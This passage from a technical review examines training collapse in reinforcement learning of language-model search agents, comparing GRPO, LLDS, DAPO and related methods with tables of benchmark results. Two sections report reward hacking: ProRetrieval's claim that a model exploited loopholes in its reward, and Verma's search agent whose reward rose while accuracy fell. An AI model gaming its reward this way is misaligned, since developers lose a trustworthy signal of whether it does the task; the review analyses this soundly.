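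The most direct evidence comes from single updates. Deng and colleagues took the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model at several points in training and sampled eight responses to each of 50 questions. They dropped questions whose responses were all correct or all wrong. For each remaining question, they made one GRPO update from the same starting weights and measured how the likelihood of its correct responses changed. Between steps 120 and 140, this likelihood fell for more than half of the questions. The sample is small, but the test shows that an update on a question can make correct answers to that question less likely.

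### A penalty for lost likelihood

The remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when responses with an advantage of zero or more lose likelihood. It treats each of the agent's turns separately. Suppose the log-probabilities of a turn's three tokens change by −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. The total has fallen, so the penalty counts the two decreases, which add up to 0.4. If the changes were −0.1, +0.3 and −0.1, the total would have risen and there would be no penalty.

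Without the penalty, the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model collapsed around step 200. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it for at least 500 steps.

The table shows how often GRPO's answers exactly match the key, as a percentage, without and with the penalty. Questions in the last four benchmarks before the average need facts from more than one source.

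| Benchmark | 3B base | 3B instruct | 7B base | 7B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 42.1 → 48.3 | 39.7 → 46.2 | 39.5 → 51.2 | 42.9 → 51.8 |
| TriviaQA | 58.3 → 63.3 | 56.5 → 62.7 | 56.0 → 67.2 | 62.3 → 67.6 |
| PopQA | 41.3 → 47.4 | 39.1 → 46.8 | 38.8 → 48.0 | 42.7 → 48.6 |
| HotpotQA | 29.7 → 45.2 | 33.1 → 44.3 | 32.6 → 48.6 | 38.6 → 49.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 27.4 → 44.3 | 31.0 → 44.7 | 29.7 → 46.9 | 34.6 → 49.0 |
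| MuSiQue | 6.6 → 19.7 | 12.4 → 19.7 | 12.5 → 23.2 | 16.2 → 22.8 |
| Bamboogle | 12.8 → 39.5 | 23.2 → 44.4 | 36.0 → 50.8 | 40.0 → 49.2 |
| Average | 31.2 → 44.0 | 33.6 → 44.1 | 35.0 → 48.0 | 39.6 → 48.3 |

The GRPO scores are those Search-R1 published for its best checkpoints before collapse, so small differences in setup may account for some of the gain. The 3-billion-parameter base model also needed a modified penalty, weaker on final-answer tokens. With the ordinary penalty, training was stable, but the agent searched only once per question and its average score rose by just 4.8 points. The modified penalty raised the number of searches above two and added another 8 points, so most of this model's improvement came from searching more often.

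The method also worked on Llama-3.2-3B, which had learned to answer without searching under plain GRPO. The model's average rose from 21.2% to 37.4%, and to 42.7% with the modified penalty.

### What could separate the explanations

Deng and colleagues discuss two rival explanations for the collapse. The SimpleTIR paper attributes it to very unlikely wrong responses with large importance weights. GRPO's clipping does not cap these weights in wrong responses, as described in the previous section. *When Speed Kills Stability* attributes the collapse to the mismatch between the sampling and training software.

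The success of LLDS does not show which explanation is right, because a penalty that keeps the policy close to the one that sampled the responses could slow a collapse whatever its cause. The early fall in reward does not show this either, because ByteDance's comparison with its bit-exact sampler, VeXact, found the same order of events when mismatch was the cause.

One result is evidence against large importance weights as the cause of the collapse. Training with GSPO also collapsed, even though GSPO greatly dilutes extreme token ratios. Adding LLDS to GSPO raised its average from 33.1% to 45.1% on the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. A stricter test would be to make only one update per batch and have the trainer calculate both probabilities in each ratio, so that every ratio is exactly 1. If training still collapsed, large ratios could not be the cause.

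Researchers could test the mismatch explanation in the same way with a bit-exact sampler. To test displacement, they could stop penalizing first queries that retrieved the same documents as a correct response, leaving everything else unchanged. If correct responses then stayed likely and training did not collapse, shared text would probably be the cause.

Deng and colleagues object that neither rival account explains why training is steadier with PPO. Their own account might explain it, because PPO's second network estimates the expected reward at each token and so can avoid penalizing a good query in a response that later goes wrong. But they trained only with GRPO and GSPO, so it remains unknown whether correct responses stay as likely during PPO training.

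### Long runs that peaked and fell

*ProRetrieval* (You, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a slower decline. Its 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes one search program per query, in a single turn. A program can combine exact filters, such as a maximum price, with searches for similar text or images. The model learned first from example programs, then from GRPO or DAPO training on 20,000 queries about a catalog of 3,000 products.

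The main measure, the share of test queries for which the top result was right, was 0.680 before reinforcement learning. GRPO raised it to a peak of 0.809 at step 300, but performance declined after step 550 and had dropped sharply by step 1,200. DAPO peaked at 0.808 at step 420 and stayed stable. On a second task, searching 5,000 emails, both methods trained smoothly to step 843 and reached about 0.91.

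You et al. attribute GRPO's decline to reward hacking, stating that the model found degenerate programs that exploited loopholes in the reward. They give little evidence for this, as they include no example of such a program and do not compare the training reward with accuracy during the decline.

The reward offers limited opportunity for hacking. It gives up to one point each for valid format, a program that runs, a correct top result and a short program. Losing accuracy on the training queries lowers the total reward unless the other terms rise to offset it. More than 99% of the trained models' programs already ran, so only the length term could make up much of the loss.

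That is possible in principle. When all four programs in a group find the right product, even a tiny difference in their length scores determines the advantages, as with DAPO's soft overlong punishment. If the policy had an 81% chance of success on every query, this would apply to 43% of groups. Training might then shorten programs until they left out conditions that harder queries need. Plotting the four terms separately and reading some programs from step 1,200 would show whether this happened. Hacking would require the total reward to hold up while accuracy fell, whereas a fall in both would mean the run collapsed.

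The explanation for DAPO's stability is also doubtful. You et al. credit its asymmetric clipping with limiting upward updates, but their DAPO runs allowed larger increases in a token's probability than GRPO, 28% compared with 20%. They tightened the lower limit instead, so updates stopped pushing a token's probability down after a 10% fall rather than 20%. That would fit the idea that penalties destabilize training, though nobody measured the likelihood of correct programs here. DAPO also resampled zero-gradient groups and weighted tokens differently, and You et al. don't report how much results varied between seeds.

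The smooth email runs are weak evidence that the problem depends on the task. They ended about 350 steps before the point where the product run's reward had dropped sharply, and the email model started at 0.891, with little left to learn. Repeated queries may have contributed to the drop in the product run. If each batch held 32 different queries, one pass through the data took 625 steps, so by step 1,200 the policy had seen nearly every query twice.

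Late declines also occur without search. In *RPO*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics for four passes through the data. With a batch size of 576, GRPO raised its average on six benchmarks from 43.4% to 49.1%. With a batch size of 18, response length collapsed around step 200 and the average fell to 34.8%. The smaller batch's noisier and far more numerous updates seem the better explanation for the collapse. Yi and colleagues blame sparse rewards and GRPO's comparisons within groups, but the successful runs had both too.

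Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, used a language model to score responses from 1 to 10. With GRPO, the reward crashed about 60% of the way through the run. They suggest that policy collapse was the likely cause. If so, it did limited damage, because the final model's average benchmark score was only 1.2 points below their best alternative's.

### One developer's search agent

Verma describes a better-documented case of reward hacking than ProRetrieval's. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 search agent and rewarded it for certain search behaviors as well as correct answers. The training reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, a divergence as defined earlier. To address this, Verma tied the behavior rewards to correctness.

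In the same project, an agent rewarded only for correct answers stopped improving around step 2,000, partly because a cap on turns cut it off before it could finish questions that needed several searches. Raising the cap to four turns improved accuracy on those questions by about 15 points.

Verma then tried to control the agent's entropy in five successive versions. In the first, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, the rollouts became alike, and learning stalled. The next two versions added a bonus for high entropy. A small bonus did not prevent the collapse, and a large one caused entropy to explode and the text to become incoherent.

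The fourth version raised the upper clipping limit, which only delayed the collapse. The fifth kept that higher limit and added Cui and colleagues' restriction on high-covariance tokens, which here blocked updates on 0.02% of all tokens. Entropy then rose and fell by smaller and smaller amounts until it settled. Verma's published curve is interpolated between a few logged values, so these oscillations are not evidence for the model in *Predictable GRPO*, although they look like the damped oscillation it describes.

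These are single runs by one author, so they do not show how often each outcome would recur. They do conflict with a simple rule for using entropy to warn of collapse in search agents, because entropy fell in Verma's first version but rose before the collapse in Deng and colleagues' runs, without any bonus. A developer who watched only for low entropy would have missed the collapses in Deng and colleagues' runs, where the likelihood of correct responses gave an earlier sign.
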